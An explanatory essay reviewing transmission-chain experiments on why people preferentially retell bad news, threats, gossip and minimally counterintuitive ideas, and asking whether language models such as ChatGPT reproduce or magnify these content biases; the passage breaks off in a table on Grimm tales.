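# Cultural transmission biases in human communication, and whether language models reproduce and magnify them

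## What is a transmission bias, and how is it measured?

Cultural transmission is the process by which information passes from person to person through imitation, teaching or language. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) distinguishes it from genetic inheritance and from what people learn on their own. People pass on recipes, gossip, religious doctrine and news this way, and they usually drop, change or add details. Over roughly a century of experiments, psychologists have found that some kinds of content regularly outlast others.

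A transmission bias is a regular preference in what people take up and pass on. Researchers use the term in cultural evolution, a field that studies cultural change with ideas adapted from biology. Large language models (programs such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from enormous amounts of human text) now summarise and rewrite a good deal of what people read. If human retelling has shaped the text they learned from, the models may have acquired the same biases and made them stronger.

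### One story, retold

The standard example is "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale that the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett (1932) gave to English readers. Two young men go down to a river to hunt seals, and warriors in a canoe ask them to join a raid. One refuses and goes home. The other goes along, and during the fighting a warrior calls out that the young man has been hit. He feels no pain and concludes that his companions are ghosts. Back in his village, he tells everyone what happened. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

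Bartlett printed one reader's version of the tale, written from memory after twenty hours. It keeps the refusal, the arrows, the battle, the black thing and the death, but leaves out the hero's wound. Instead, "some one" is injured, and the ghosts are now the enemy. Only the wound could explain the hero's death, so the death is unexplained in the new version, and anyone who knew only that version could not recover the explanation.

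Bartlett also studied how texts change as they pass from person to person, using a method he called serial reproduction. One participant read a text and wrote it out from memory, the next participant read that version and did the same, and so on. As Mesoudi and Whiten describe, texts became much shorter along these chains, and only the gist remained. Participants also made the tales more coherent and familiar by cutting supernatural events that made no sense to them or replacing these with ordinary ones. Bartlett explained this with the idea of a schema, a framework of existing knowledge that a person uses to reconstruct what they have read.

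A text loses more accuracy when it passes from person to person than when one person recalls it repeatedly. In *Bartlett revisited*, an experiment with word lists, accuracy held steady when the same person recalled a list again and again, but fell markedly when each person learned the list from the previous person's recall.

Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that Bartlett's results do not show that memory is always unreliable, although textbooks often say they do. He picked folk tales partly because he expected them to change in transmission, and his theory implies that material which already fits people's schemas should survive fairly well. A transmission chain therefore loses some kinds of material faster than others, which makes it useful for finding out what people favour.

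### Content, speakers and faults

A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some information more than other information because of its content. For example, a rumour about an affair may spread further than one about a timetable, whoever starts it. Experiments have produced evidence of content biases towards bad news, threats, social information, details that fit gender stereotypes, and ideas with a small impossible element.

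People also have preferences about whom to copy. The best known is prestige bias, the tendency to learn from people of high standing. Stubbersfield (2022), in *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, groups it with the context biases, which depend on the source or situation rather than the message. Content and context biases can operate at the same time, and an experiment can compare their effects. In one by Berl and colleagues, described in Stubbersfield's review, listeners heard stories told in regional accents of high or low prestige. The content of the stories influenced what listeners passed on more than the accent did.

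Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, defines "bias" in the statistical sense, as a departure from random copying, so the word implies no blame here. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, distinguish this from "algorithmic bias", which normally means that a system is doing something wrong, such as treating a group unfairly. A content bias may be harmful, harmless or useful depending on the task. PsyPost's *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias* (2023) quotes the example of a model that gives a climber daily advice, which ought to give extra weight to a storm forecast. A model that summarises the news probably ought not to treat every threat that way.

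### Three points at which a bias can act

Someone who sees a headline about contaminated meat might not read the article. If they read it, they might forget it by the next day, and if they remember it, they might not mention it at dinner. *Corpses, Maggots, Poodles and Rats* (Eriksson and Coultas, 2014) separates these points into three phases of transmission: choose-to-receive, encode-and-retrieve (storing the material in memory and recalling it) and choose-to-transmit.

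Most chain experiments test only memory, because the experimenter picks the story and the instructions require participants to pass something on. Their results may not carry over to the phases in which people choose what to receive and whether to pass it on. Stubbersfield notes that a disgusting urban legend can hold people's attention and stay in their memory, yet concern about what others will think can stop them from repeating it. The gap may be wider online, where people can share an article without remembering it, so a preference that works through memory would not affect what they share.

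*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) used the same short stories to study both retelling and sharing. In one experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in chains. In the other, 1,200 people said whether they would share them, either anonymously on a large network or with friends. Negative content had an advantage in both experiments. Stories containing a threat survived retelling better than their neutral versions but had no significant advantage in sharing. This doesn't rule out an advantage, because the sharing estimates leaned the same way but were too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and participants only reported what they would do. Still, the retelling results alone would not have supported predictions about social media.

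### From Bartlett's chains to modern ones

Bartlett ran his early experiments between 1913 and 1916, and he read through the results to see what had changed and how. Later psychologists called this methodologically loose. Wagoner (2015), in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*, replies that they were applying a standard that became dominant only in the 1960s, under which an experimenter varies one thing, holds the rest constant and tests the outcome statistically on a large sample. Whether or not the criticism is fair, a claim about content bias does need that kind of comparison. The ghosts vanished, but to attribute this to a content bias, one has to know whether comparable material without ghosts would have lasted longer.

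Acerbi's retelling experiment is a good example of current practice. He wrote each story in two versions that differed in one detail. The story meant to test disgust reported a disease outbreak at a fictional hospital. One version gave contaminated faeces in the toilets as the likely source, while the neutral version stated that the disease could spread by touch. The first participant in a chain read the text, moved to a new screen and rewrote it as if telling a friend. The second participant did the same with the first's retelling, and the third with the second's. Acerbi ran 60 chains for each version of each story.

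The coders divided each original text into nine to eleven items and checked every rewriting for each one. For the hospital story, "the largest outbreak in some number of years" was one item and the correct number of years was another, so a participant who incorrectly wrote "20 years" kept the first and lost the second. Acerbi scored all the texts. An independent coder who did not know the predictions also scored half of them, and the two agreed 94% of the time. The statistical analysis accounted for the three texts in a chain not being independent, because an item lost at the first step is unlikely to reappear.

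Retention at a given step is the share of the original items still present at that step. In another common design, a single story contains both kinds of content, and the experimenter compares their retention. A hypothetical example is a newspaper article about a ferry line with ten pieces of bad news (a broken ramp, a cancelled sailing) and ten of good news (a new café, a punctual week).

| Version | Bad items left | Good items left | Retention of bad | Retention of good | Bad items as share of what is left |
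|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original article | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| First retelling | 8 | 6 | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Second retelling | 6 | 3 | 60% | 30% | 67% |
| Third retelling | 5 | 2 | 50% | 20% | 71% |

Both good and bad news are lost along the chain, and the bias is the difference between their rates of loss. The last version can therefore be much gloomier than the first even if nobody invents any bad news. Between the second and third retellings, the gap in retention stays at 30 percentage points, while the share of bad news keeps rising. Reporting only the gap can make the chain look stable, while reporting only the share can make it look as if it is getting worse.

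### What the method leaves out

Studies usually use few stories. Acerbi used one per bias, which is common, and sixty chains for each version give a decent estimate for that story but don't show how another would fare. Results can also vary between runs. Acerbi ran everything twice and pooled the data. When the runs are analysed separately, the favoured content did better in four of six retelling comparisons.

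Retelling a story in a laboratory also differs from retelling it in ordinary life. Bartlett thought that the experimental conditions strongly encouraged people to abbreviate, and he conceded that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners, who can interrupt, look bored or ask about a missing detail. Some experimenters tell participants that another person will read their version and some do not, and Stubbersfield reports that this alone can change which biases appear. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, accept the further criticism that people outside the laboratory often learn from several sources rather than from one person on one occasion. They argue that an experiment, like a model, is useful because it leaves things out. This seems right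 for testing whether some content can have an advantage, but much less reassuring for estimating how large that advantage is in ordinary life.

The hardest choice is the control condition, the content that the experimenter compares with the supposedly favoured kind. Acerbi found no advantage for disgust in the hospital story. This may be because disgust confers none, or because both versions described an infectious outbreak and, as he acknowledges, the "neutral" one may have set off the same wariness about disease. His test of negative content compared bad news only with neutral news, not with good news, so any emotional content might have done as well. Because he scored the whole story, his figures measure whether one vivid detail helps the entire text survive, while the ferry table measures whether bad items outlive good ones in the same text.

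### Putting a language model in the chain

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers run text from websites, books and encyclopedias through it, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). An automatic procedure then adjusts the numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. After a huge number of these adjustments, the developers have a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. They then fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses and on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it more likely to produce the kind of answers people rate highly. The public version of ChatGPT is a fine-tuned model. A model can come to favor bad news without anyone instructing it to at either stage.

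A language model can take a person's place in a transmission chain with hardly any change to the procedure. Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave ChatGPT stories from earlier experiments on people and asked it to shorten them, with permission to leave things out. They fed each summary back with the same request until the chain had three steps, ran five chains per study, and scored retention as they would for human participants. However, a person in Acerbi's experiment had to rewrite the story after it had left the screen, while a model works with the text in front of it, so its omissions are not forgetting in the ordinary sense. Summarising a story is also not quite the same task as retelling it.

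### Magnified compared with what?

A language model reproduces a human transmission bias if it favours the same kind of content as people do. It magnifies the bias if it favours that content more strongly than some baseline, which can be the source text, a human reteller or the facts of the world.

Whether a model magnifies bad news depends on what its output is compared with. In the ferry example, suppose that a model also retells the article three times and ends with six bad items and four good ones. Its version is 60% bad news, up from 50% in the original article, so the model has magnified the bad news relative to its source. The human chain ended at 71%, so the model has toned the bad news down relative to people, and an editor who replaced the human retellers with it would get a more balanced text. Now suppose that the ferry company's log shows trouble on one crossing in ten. Compared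 with the log, the model's version is far too negative, but so was the original article. A perfect copy of the article would also be too negative, even though it would magnify nothing relative to its source.

The source text is the easiest of these baselines to exceed. If a model shortens a story and keeps a larger share of the bad items than of the good ones, the proportion of bad news rises, so any content bias counts as magnification of the source. Showing that a model is more biased than people requires human participants who do the same task on the same text, and a comparison of the size of the two biases as well as their direction. Acerbi and Stubbersfield ran no new human participants, but compared ChatGPT's preferences with published human findings. Their warning that models could magnify human tendencies refers to a possible later effect on readers. They write that a model summarising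 science for journalists may favour content that fits these biases, "although not necessarily more so than a human editor".

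## Why do people pass on bad news, threats and gossip?

People retelling a story tend to keep more of its bad news, warnings and gossip than of the rest. Derex and colleagues list the advantages of negative and of social information among the key findings of two decades of experiments. The evidence for the overall pattern is good, but the evidence on the details is patchy. Much of it comes from a small number of texts, the three kinds of content overlap (a warning is nearly always bad news), and some studies have found the opposite. The usual explanation is that ignoring a true warning does more harm than heeding a false one, which explains some of the findings much better than others.

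### Bad news

In *The sky is falling* (2017), Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues directly tested negativity bias, the tendency for bad news to survive retelling better than comparable good news. They sent a story about a flight to Australia along 92 chains of four people. The story contained clearly good events, clearly bad events and ambiguous events. An invented example of an ambiguous event is the airline moving a passenger to another seat, which could be an upgrade or a nuisance. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and people increasingly gave the ambiguous events a negative meaning as the story moved along the chain.

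Omission alone can't produce that second result. In the ferry example, the article grows gloomier only because the good items disappear faster, whereas these retellers turned ambiguous events into bad news. The better the bad events survived, the more negatively the ambiguous ones were interpreted.

Bebbington and colleagues expected anxious people to pass on more bad news, but showing participants videos that raised or lowered their anxiety made no difference. Commenting in Cognition and Culture's online journal club (*The sky is falling*, 2017), Thomas Müller pointed out that the experiment had no group whose anxiety was left alone, and suggested measuring how anxious people are in general. The experiment showed that bad events outlasted good ones, but it didn't compare good events with neutral ones. Müller suspected that the good events would have outlasted the neutral ones.

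In another comment there, James Winters described similar results from Moussaïd and colleagues (2015), who had people pass information about a risk along chains. Negative statements travelled further than positive ones and made up a growing share of what remained, although some people amplified the positive side.

Not all bad content has this advantage. *Social transmission favours the morally good over the merely arousing* used transmission chains to test whether negativity bias would favour stories of bad behaviour, and found that people retold morally good content more faithfully than neutral or morally bad content. A bias towards bad events evidently doesn't necessarily extend to bad behaviour.

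### Threats

Some bad news is also a warning of danger, such as a report that a hair dye burns the scalp rather than just smelling unpleasant. In *Origins of sinister rumors* (2018), Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer tried to separate threats from other drawbacks. According to the American Council on Science and Health, they wrote short descriptions of a hair dye, running shoes and an acne medication. Each description had two sentences about a threat, two about some other drawback and four neutral ones. Twenty-five volunteers chose seven of the eight sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six of those seven, and so on for five steps. Nobody had to remember the sentences, so the experiment tested what people choose to transmit.

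Threats survived better than other drawbacks and much better than neutral sentences. In a second study, Blaine and Boyer described the threat as rare or gave it a probability of 2%, and it still survived best. A third study added good points that were very likely to apply, some with a stated probability of 95%. Threats again survived best, with the good points close behind. Blaine and Boyer also asked people which sentences they wanted to know more about, and participants chose the unlikely threats 63% of the time, compared with 38% for the other drawbacks and 34% for the good points.

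The abstract, which Marginal Revolution (2017) reproduces, concludes that a general negativity or emotionality bias does not cause the preference for threats. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* likewise describes the preference as a more specific bias. The first study supports this reasonably well, since threats did better than other bad news in a direct comparison. The third fits less well with any account in which danger outweighs everything else, because near-certain good news did almost as well. Product descriptions also favour warnings, since a possible injury is one of the more useful things to tell a buyer. The threats were all physical, so the results may not apply to dangers such as losing a job or a reputation.

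### Gossip

Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) asked whether people remember information about how others deal with one another better than other information. They ran two experiments, each with ten chains of four participants. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), an Edinburgh master's dissertation that partly repeated the study, reproduces the texts from those experiments.

In the first experiment, participants read three short paragraphs and wrote down what they remembered. One was gossip about a student called Nancy, who is pregnant by a married professor and threatens to tell his wife. Another gave ordinary facts about Nancy, such as her degree course and her parents' jobs, and the third described the city of Denver. The experimenters divided the texts into propositions (roughly, single statements) and counted how many appeared in what participants wrote. Participants recalled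 more of the gossip than of either other text, and their recall of those two did not differ.

In the first experiment, the gossip was a story but the other paragraphs were lists of facts, so for the second, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar wrote every paragraph as a chain of causes. In one, Nancy's alarm clock breaks, so she oversleeps and misses a lecture. In another, Colorado's dry summers lead to forest fires, whose smoke contributes to global warming. They also added a social story without any scandal, in which Nancy gets lost on the way to a swimming pool and asks an old man for directions, and he asks a bus driver. Both the gossip and the swimming-pool story survived better than the paragraphs about the alarm clock and the fires. The gossip had no significant advantage over the swimming-pool story, so they concluded that people favour social information in general.

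Whether scandal adds anything is less settled than this suggests. A reanalysis with newer statistical methods, *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, found that people recalled more propositions correctly from the gossip than from the swimming-pool story, but not more propositions in total. The Edinburgh dissertation also found that people recalled gossip far more accurately than the plain social story, but found no clear difference between social and non-social stories. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* found no significant difference between gossip and basic social interaction in its creation-myth experiment, but it defined gossip by the presence of third parties rather than by how lurid the events were.

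When an experiment uses only one paragraph for each kind of content, its result can easily depend on an accident of the writing. Nancy reaches the pool but misses the lecture, so one explanation tested in the dissertation was that people prefer stories in which someone succeeds. The successful and unsuccessful versions of the individual story did not differ significantly. Other experiments do support the broader preference for social content. Stubbersfield cites work with political information and with children, and a 2015 experiment with urban legends in which social information survived retelling better than threats did. Social information had no advantage in that experiment when people chose which legends to read or pass on, so the preference may be mainly an effect of memory.

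The usual explanation, known as the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, is that human intelligence evolved largely to handle cooperation and competition in large groups. People who kept track of alliances and betrayals would have done better than people who didn't. Robin Dunbar has argued that language itself also developed partly for following what others in the group were doing. His version predicts an extra advantage for gossip, but experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

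### The cost of believing the wrong thing

The leading explanation for warnings depends on how much harm a listener risks by believing a false claim or rejecting a true one. Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014), in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, start from the observation that people have to take a great deal on trust, because even those who follow a useful custom often don't know why it works. How much trust is worthwhile depends on which mistake does more harm.

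Suppose someone hears that the berries by the river are poisonous and thinks there is a 5% chance that this is true. Avoiding safe berries means missing a meal, which counts as a harm of 1. Eating poisonous ones causes a serious illness, which counts as a harm of 100.

| Response to the rumour | Cost if it is true | Cost if it is false | Average cost at a 5% chance of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe it and avoid the berries | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
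| Reject it and eat the berries | 100 | 0 | 5 |

Believing the rumour leads to a smaller loss on average, even though it is very probably false. In general, let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *F* the loss from heeding a false warning and *M* the loss from ignoring a true one. The average loss is (1 − *p*)*F* from heeding the warning and *pM* from ignoring it. Heeding it is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). Here *M* is 100 times *F*, so the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%.

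Now suppose the rumour is about good berries on a distant hill. Rejecting a true report means missing a meal, and believing a false one means a wasted walk. If these losses are equally bad, the rumour is worth acting on only when it is at least 50% likely to be true, so someone who gives it a 5% chance should stay at home. Some unlikely reports of benefits are still worth believing, such as news of a beached whale that could feed a village. But Fessler and colleagues argue that neither error is consistently worse for reports of benefits, whereas for hazards, missing a real danger is usually much worse than believing a false warning. Natural selection could therefore have made people generally inclined to believe warnings. They compare this to a smoke detector, which is sensitive enough to go off over burnt toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

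The table shows that people are better off leaving the berries alone, but they can do that while thinking the rumour is probably nonsense. Selection might have made people cautious without making them credulous, so the claim about belief needs its own evidence.

Fessler and colleagues found that volunteers rated the same facts as truer when the wording emphasised a hazard rather than a benefit. They recruited 202 unpaid Americans through online advertisements for a study called "Truth or Trash?" and asked them to rate statements, supposedly from the news, on a scale from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (totally true). The key statements covered ten facts, each worded to emphasise either the hazard, for example by giving the percentage of people who come to harm while pursuing some benefit, or the benefit, by giving the percentage who obtain it unharmed. Each volunteer saw only one wording of each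 fact. The average rating was 4.74 for hazards and 4.34 for benefits, a difference of about half a standard deviation that did not come from any single statement.

Because the two wordings described the same fact, prior knowledge can't easily explain the gap. The wordings do imply different things about the speaker, since one sounds like a warning and the other like a tip. Fessler and colleagues accept this and regard it as part of the mechanism, which, in their account, evolved to deal with warnings from other people. In a second study, the difference was largest among people who saw the world as a dangerous place. Beliefs about hazards also predominated in both the urban legends they collected from the internet and the supernatural beliefs they examined from a representative sample of the world's cultures. This fits their theory, but it could also happen if people invented more frightening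 legends than pleasant ones and passed on both equally.

People also need a reason to repeat a warning they believe. One reason is concern for the listener, who also stands to lose more by ignoring a true warning than by heeding a false one. There may be a more selfish reason too. In five studies reported in *Threat-related information suggests competence* (2015), Boyer and Parren asked participants which of two sources was more knowledgeable, when only one had mentioned a danger. The results suggest that people see the source who mentions danger as more competent, so a person could gain standing from a warning that is of no use to anyone.

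The argument about warnings fits Blaine and Boyer's results well. It predicts that people will pass on threats more readily than drawbacks that call for no precaution, and it implies that even a 2% risk can be worth passing on if the harm is at least 49 times as bad as the precaution. It fits the flight to Australia less well, because hearing about a bad journey someone else has already finished gives the listener little to guard against. Explaining such cases requires assuming that people are generally sensitive to bad events, even when no action would help. Fessler and colleagues do assume this, and point to negativity bias in many other species, but the argument about warnings doesn't establish it.

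### Rarity, plot and excitement

Bad news might also spread because it is unusual. Most flights arrive with the luggage on board, so a listener learns almost nothing from a report that one did. Information theory measures the information in an event as log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is its probability. An event that happens half the time carries 1 bit, and one that happens one time in 64 carries 6. If bad events are generally rarer than good ones, people who pass on whatever is informative will pass on a lot of bad news even if they have no preference for it.

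If bad news spreads because it is rare, stories of rare good luck should spread as well as stories of rare bad luck. Surprise does seem to help, since Stubbersfield cites studies in which people were more willing to share surprising experiences and news articles. To separate the effects of rarity and badness, a study would have to compare good and bad events that are equally unusual. Blaine and Boyer's third study instead compared unlikely dangers with likely benefits. The "Truth or Trash?" study comes closer because its paired statements contained the same information, but it measured whether people believed the statements, not whether they passed them on.

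People may also pass on bad events because they hold stories together. Piers Kelly, in the Cognition and Culture discussion, argued that problems make for interesting plots and that without a problem there is nothing to resolve. If a traveller misses a connection and spends the night in an airport, a reteller who drops the missed connection leaves the night in the airport unexplained. An upgrade to a better seat can be dropped without leaving a gap in the story. Kelly wondered whether participants would favour bad events as strongly if they thought the story was true, because people forgive a true story for being dull. The role of bad events in the plot could explain a good part of the result with the flight, but it can't explain the results with product descriptions or news statements, which have no plot.

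How strongly a story makes people feel may matter more than whether the feeling is pleasant. Stubbersfield and two colleagues (2017) compared urban legends that provoked different emotions and found that people retold the more arousing ones (those that got people more worked up) more faithfully, whichever emotion was involved. Berger and Milkman (2012) found something similar for online sharing, which Acerbi cites as evidence that emotional content spreads whether it is positive or negative. Fessler and colleagues note that negative events generally arouse people more than positive ones. When an experiment finds an advantage for bad news, the cause may therefore be arousal, unless the good news was equally arousing.

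### What people choose to repeat

In Acerbi's sharing experiment, the odds that a participant would share the negative version of a story were nearly twice the odds for the neutral version, both anonymously and with friends. But participants were slightly less willing to share the disgusting version of the hospital story anonymously than the neutral version. Overall, out of 1,800 opportunities in each condition, they said they would share only 482 times anonymously and 322 times with friends.

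When Acerbi's two runs are analysed separately, the supposedly attractive content had a significant advantage in only two of twelve sharing comparisons, compared with four of six in retelling. He tentatively suggests that online sharing may be less biased than word of mouth, and that this may help explain why fake news spreads less widely than its appeal would suggest. But counting significant results is a crude way to compare two experiments. Acerbi also notes that a small advantage could grow on a real platform, where each share shows the story to more people, whereas his participants saw the two versions equally often.

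Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) found the opposite preference. In the first two studies of *Individual choose-to-transmit decisions*, Americans more often chose to pass on positive, unexciting stories. Boyer co-wrote the paper, so the same researcher has found that people favour passing on threats with one kind of material but not with another. The audience may explain some of the difference. According to Stubbersfield, the participants favoured positive stories when talking to strangers and negative ones only when talking to friends.

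Studies from the 1970s and 1980s had already found that people hold back bad news because they don't want to upset the listener or make a poor impression. Fay and colleagues (2021) varied the social setting in which people passed on a story, and the advantage of negative content weakened as the setting became more social. According to Stubbersfield, the advantage vanished when the listener was present. Group loyalty also affects what people pass on. When they talk to a fellow member, people are more likely to share a bad rumour about their own group than a good one, but when they talk to a member of another group, they favour good rumours about that group.

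These findings give some reason to expect more negativity online, where the listener is usually out of sight, and evidence from outside the laboratory mostly supports this. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why social media users like sharing negative news* reports that users share negative news articles to social media more than other articles, despite any worry about seeming gloomy. Robertson and colleagues (2023) linked negative words in headlines to more clicks, though clicks reflect what people choose to read rather than what they pass on. Stubbersfield cites a study of tweets alleging voter fraud (Youngblood and colleagues, 2021) as evidence that content influences the spread of conspiracy theories at least as much as its source does. Offline, Walker and Blaine (1991) planted good and bad rumours on an American college campus, and the bad ones spread more widely.

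The campus study is valuable because the researchers chose the rumours. In records of ordinary news sharing, the bad stories may also be the more important ones, and people may share them because they are important.

### Other countries, and the feeling of a story

Most of this evidence comes from Britain and the United States, and some of it doesn't hold in other cultures. Eriksson and Coultas had found that Americans preferred to share more disgusting stories. Their follow-up with de Barra (2016) found the same preference among Americans, but Indian participants preferred stories that evoked happiness or surprise. The Indian participants also didn't show the recall advantage for disgusting stories. In another study, European Americans reported more positive memories because they considered them more relevant, not because they remembered more of them, while East Asian Americans treated good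 and bad memories alike. Age also matters, since older adults tend to notice and remember positive material more.

The largest study of emotion in retelling found less drift than the chain experiments might suggest. *Quantifying the retention of emotions across story retellings* (He, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2023) analysed 25,728 retellings by 11,801 people. The originals were 97 versions of 15 basic stories about joy, sadness, embarrassment, disgust or risk, with endings that varied in emotional intensity. In one story, a lonely student either sees the weather improve or falls in love. None of the stories named its emotion. Over three retellings, the average length fell from 183 words to 50, yet the emotion and its intensity remained recognisable. The researchers measured this with RoBERTa, a language model they had trained, with the help of human ratings, to classify the stories.

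Risk and disgust survived least well of the five, which fits poorly with the idea that threats have a special advantage. The result for risk may be partly due to how those stories are written. In one, a man called Taylor is excited about investing in a small energy company, and the danger comes from the final detail, that he puts in all his savings and a large loan. A reteller who shortens the ending to "he invested" removes most of the risk. It is harder to remove the emotion from an embarrassing or sad story with such a small cut.

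The studies also differ in what they count, and most chain experiments leave out anything a reteller adds. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* raises the possibility that people keep particular negative details while adding new material that keeps the overall emotion steady. Someone retelling the ferry article might keep the broken ramp, forget the new café and add that the crew were lovely. A coder checking the retelling against a list of the original items would record a shift towards bad news, even though a reader might notice no change in mood.

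Pacific Standard's *News on Scary Subjects Gets More Negative as It Spreads* describes work by Hills and Jagiello, who found that news about things people already fear became more negative as it passed along chains of people. They suggest that people trust messages from their peers and may use them to confirm the frightening facts, disregarding the positive side of balanced information.

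## Why do slightly impossible ideas spread?

Folktales and religions are full of things that cannot happen, such as frogs talking, spirits passing through walls and statues hearing prayers. A preference for bad news, threats and gossip doesn't explain why such details last, since a talking frog may be none of these. The best-known explanation comes from the anthropologist Pascal Boyer. In *Cognitive Aspects of Religious Ontologies*, he argues that an idea is easy to remember and pass on if it breaks a few of people's basic expectations and leaves the rest intact. Researchers call this a minimally counterintuitive idea. Several experiments have found that people remember such ideas better than ordinary ones, but others have found no difference or the reverse. Even where there is an advantage, it isn't clear that the impossibility itself causes it.

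### One broken expectation

In Boyer's account, children everywhere have learned by about the age of six to expect different things of people, animals, plants, natural objects and human-made objects. They expect a solid object to be in one place at a time, an animal to have young of its own kind, and a person, unlike a table, to have beliefs and wishes. People apply these expectations automatically and rarely put them into words.

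An idea can break ordinary expectations about a category in two ways. A violation removes a feature that things in the category normally have, as with a table that vanishes now and then. A transfer adds a feature from another category, as with a statue that listens. A gingerbread house is strange but still behaves like an ordinary object, so researchers class it as bizarre. An idea can also be familiar and widely believed and still break these expectations. Angels conflict with ordinary expectations about bodies, even for someone who has heard about them every week since childhood, and Boyer thinks such ideas are most striking when people take them to be real.

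*The Memorability of Supernatural Concepts* uses a dog as its example. The table adds what a listener could work out about each version of the dog.

| Idea | What it breaks | What a listener can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| A dog | Nothing | It gets hungry, grows old and can't leave a locked room |
| A dog that talks | Animals don't use language | All of that, and it may have overheard a secret and might repeat it |
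| A dog that talks, walks through walls and is in several places at once | Expectations about solid objects as well | Locking it up is pointless, and "where was it last night?" has no clear answer |

A talking dog is striking because it breaks an expectation, and it is easy to tell stories about because everything else people know about dogs still applies. Each further impossibility makes less of that knowledge usable. *Counterintuitive Pseudoscience Propagates by Exploiting the Mind's Communication Evaluation Mechanisms* gives the extreme example of a ghost that knows nothing and could never interact with the world, which leaves people with nothing to say about it.

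How well an idea spreads also depends on which expectation it breaks. Boyer compares spirits, which have ordinary minds but impossible bodies, with zombies, which have ordinary bodies but no minds of their own. Belief in spirits is far more widespread, probably because a listener can reason about what a spirit knows or wants. People who believe in zombies also believe that someone with an ordinary mind controls the zombies.

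People rely on the intact expectations even when these contradict what they say they believe. Boyer describes a study by Barrett and Keil (1996) in which most participants said that God could attend to everything at once. But when they recalled stories about God, they wrongly remembered God dealing with one problem and then turning to another.

### Does the impossible part survive?

Bartlett's readers dropped the ghosts from the story or replaced them with something ordinary, which seems to contradict the theory that slightly impossible ideas spread well. Boyer replies that the story was foreign to these readers as well as supernatural, and either could explain why the ghosts were lost. Later experimenters therefore invented material in which everything was equally unfamiliar.

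Barrett and Nyhof (2001), in *Spreading non-natural concepts*, reported four experiments on such ideas. In one, 48 American students recalled the expectation-breaking items in unfamiliar folk stories better than the mundane ones. In another, 52 students retold a written story in a version of Bartlett's serial reproduction, and the counterintuitive items survived better than both common and bizarre ones. Two further experiments found the same with spoken stories, and the advantage was still there three months later. The advantage over bizarre items suggests that strangeness alone doesn't explain the result, but it may not hold for every category. In Barrett's earlier work, as Boyer describes it, counterintuitive items beat ordinary ones in all categories, but Boyer reports an advantage over merely odd items only for persons.

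Boyer and Ramble (2001), in *Cognitive templates for religious concepts*, tested recall in France, Gabon and Nepal. Their items had the same structure as religious ideas but did not come from any religion the participants knew. In the first two experiments, participants recalled slightly impossible ideas better than ordinary ones, as expected.

Boyer also describes a test of whether people remember the strangest items best. It included artefacts that stay in one place, disappear now and then, have offspring, or have offspring of a different species. People remembered the last kind, the strangest, less well than artefacts that disappeared or had ordinary offspring, but better than those that stayed in one place.

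These results have held up only in part. Willard, Henrich and Norenzayan (2016), in *Memory and Belief in the Transmission of Counterintuitive Content*, repeated Boyer and Ramble's task with 89 students, who read about a visit to a museum on another planet. Five minutes later, the students recalled an average of 3.3 of the 12 counterintuitive exhibits and 2.3 of the 12 ordinary ones. After a week, the averages were 2.2 and 1.6. The five-minute difference was a little over half a standard deviation, similar to what Willard and colleagues estimated for the original experiment, which had only 18 participants.

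The advantage was much harder to find in other material. When Willard and colleagues wrote folktales in ordinary and counterintuitive versions, students recalled 41% of the ordinary versions and 36% to 38% of the counterintuitive ones, but the difference was not reliable. In summaries of science news, counterintuitive stories had a small advantage that was significant in one statistical analysis but not in another. Willard and colleagues suggest that the plot or social content of the folktales may have masked the effect, which would mean that it is weak in the kind of text it is supposed to explain.

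*Memory and Mystery* (Norenzayan, Atran and colleagues, 2006) found the reverse. In the study, 94 American students tried to memorise lists of 18 two-word items. Some items were ordinary ("closing door", "thirsty cat"), and others swapped the descriptions ("thirsty door", "closing cat"), so that each word was equally likely to appear in either kind. After three minutes, students scored 63% on the ordinary items and 54% on the counterintuitive ones. A week later they scored 28% and 22%. Norenzayan and colleagues later found the same result with Itza' Maya villagers in Mexico.

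They suggest that visitors to a science-fiction museum expect marvels and that participants in a retelling experiment want to tell an interesting story, whereas a simple memory test gives people no reason to favour the impossible. The choice of items may also have affected the result. A thirsty door is imaginable, but it is hard to say what a "closing cat" or a "contrived dog" would be, so the test may partly have compared phrases that made sense with phrases that didn't.

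### Why Cinderella and not "The Donkey Lettuce"?

Norenzayan and colleagues focused more on whole lists than on single items. After a week, students remembered most from the list with 13 ordinary items and 5 counterintuitive ones, although the difference was barely significant and the list had shown no such advantage on the first day. They proposed that a few impossible elements help people remember the rest of the material. This would explain why successful stories are mostly mundane. "Little Red Riding Hood" has just two impossible elements, the talking wolf and the rescue of the girl and her grandmother alive from its belly.

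To test this outside the laboratory, they used the 200 tales collected by the Brothers Grimm. They searched for each title on Google, in German and English, and selected 21 tales with many results (8,404 pages on average) and 21 of similar length with few (148 pages). Two raters who didn't know the hypothesis counted the counterintuitive elements in each. An element that recurred, such as a talking mirror, counted once.

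| Counterintuitive elements | Tales | Famous tales | Share famous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% |
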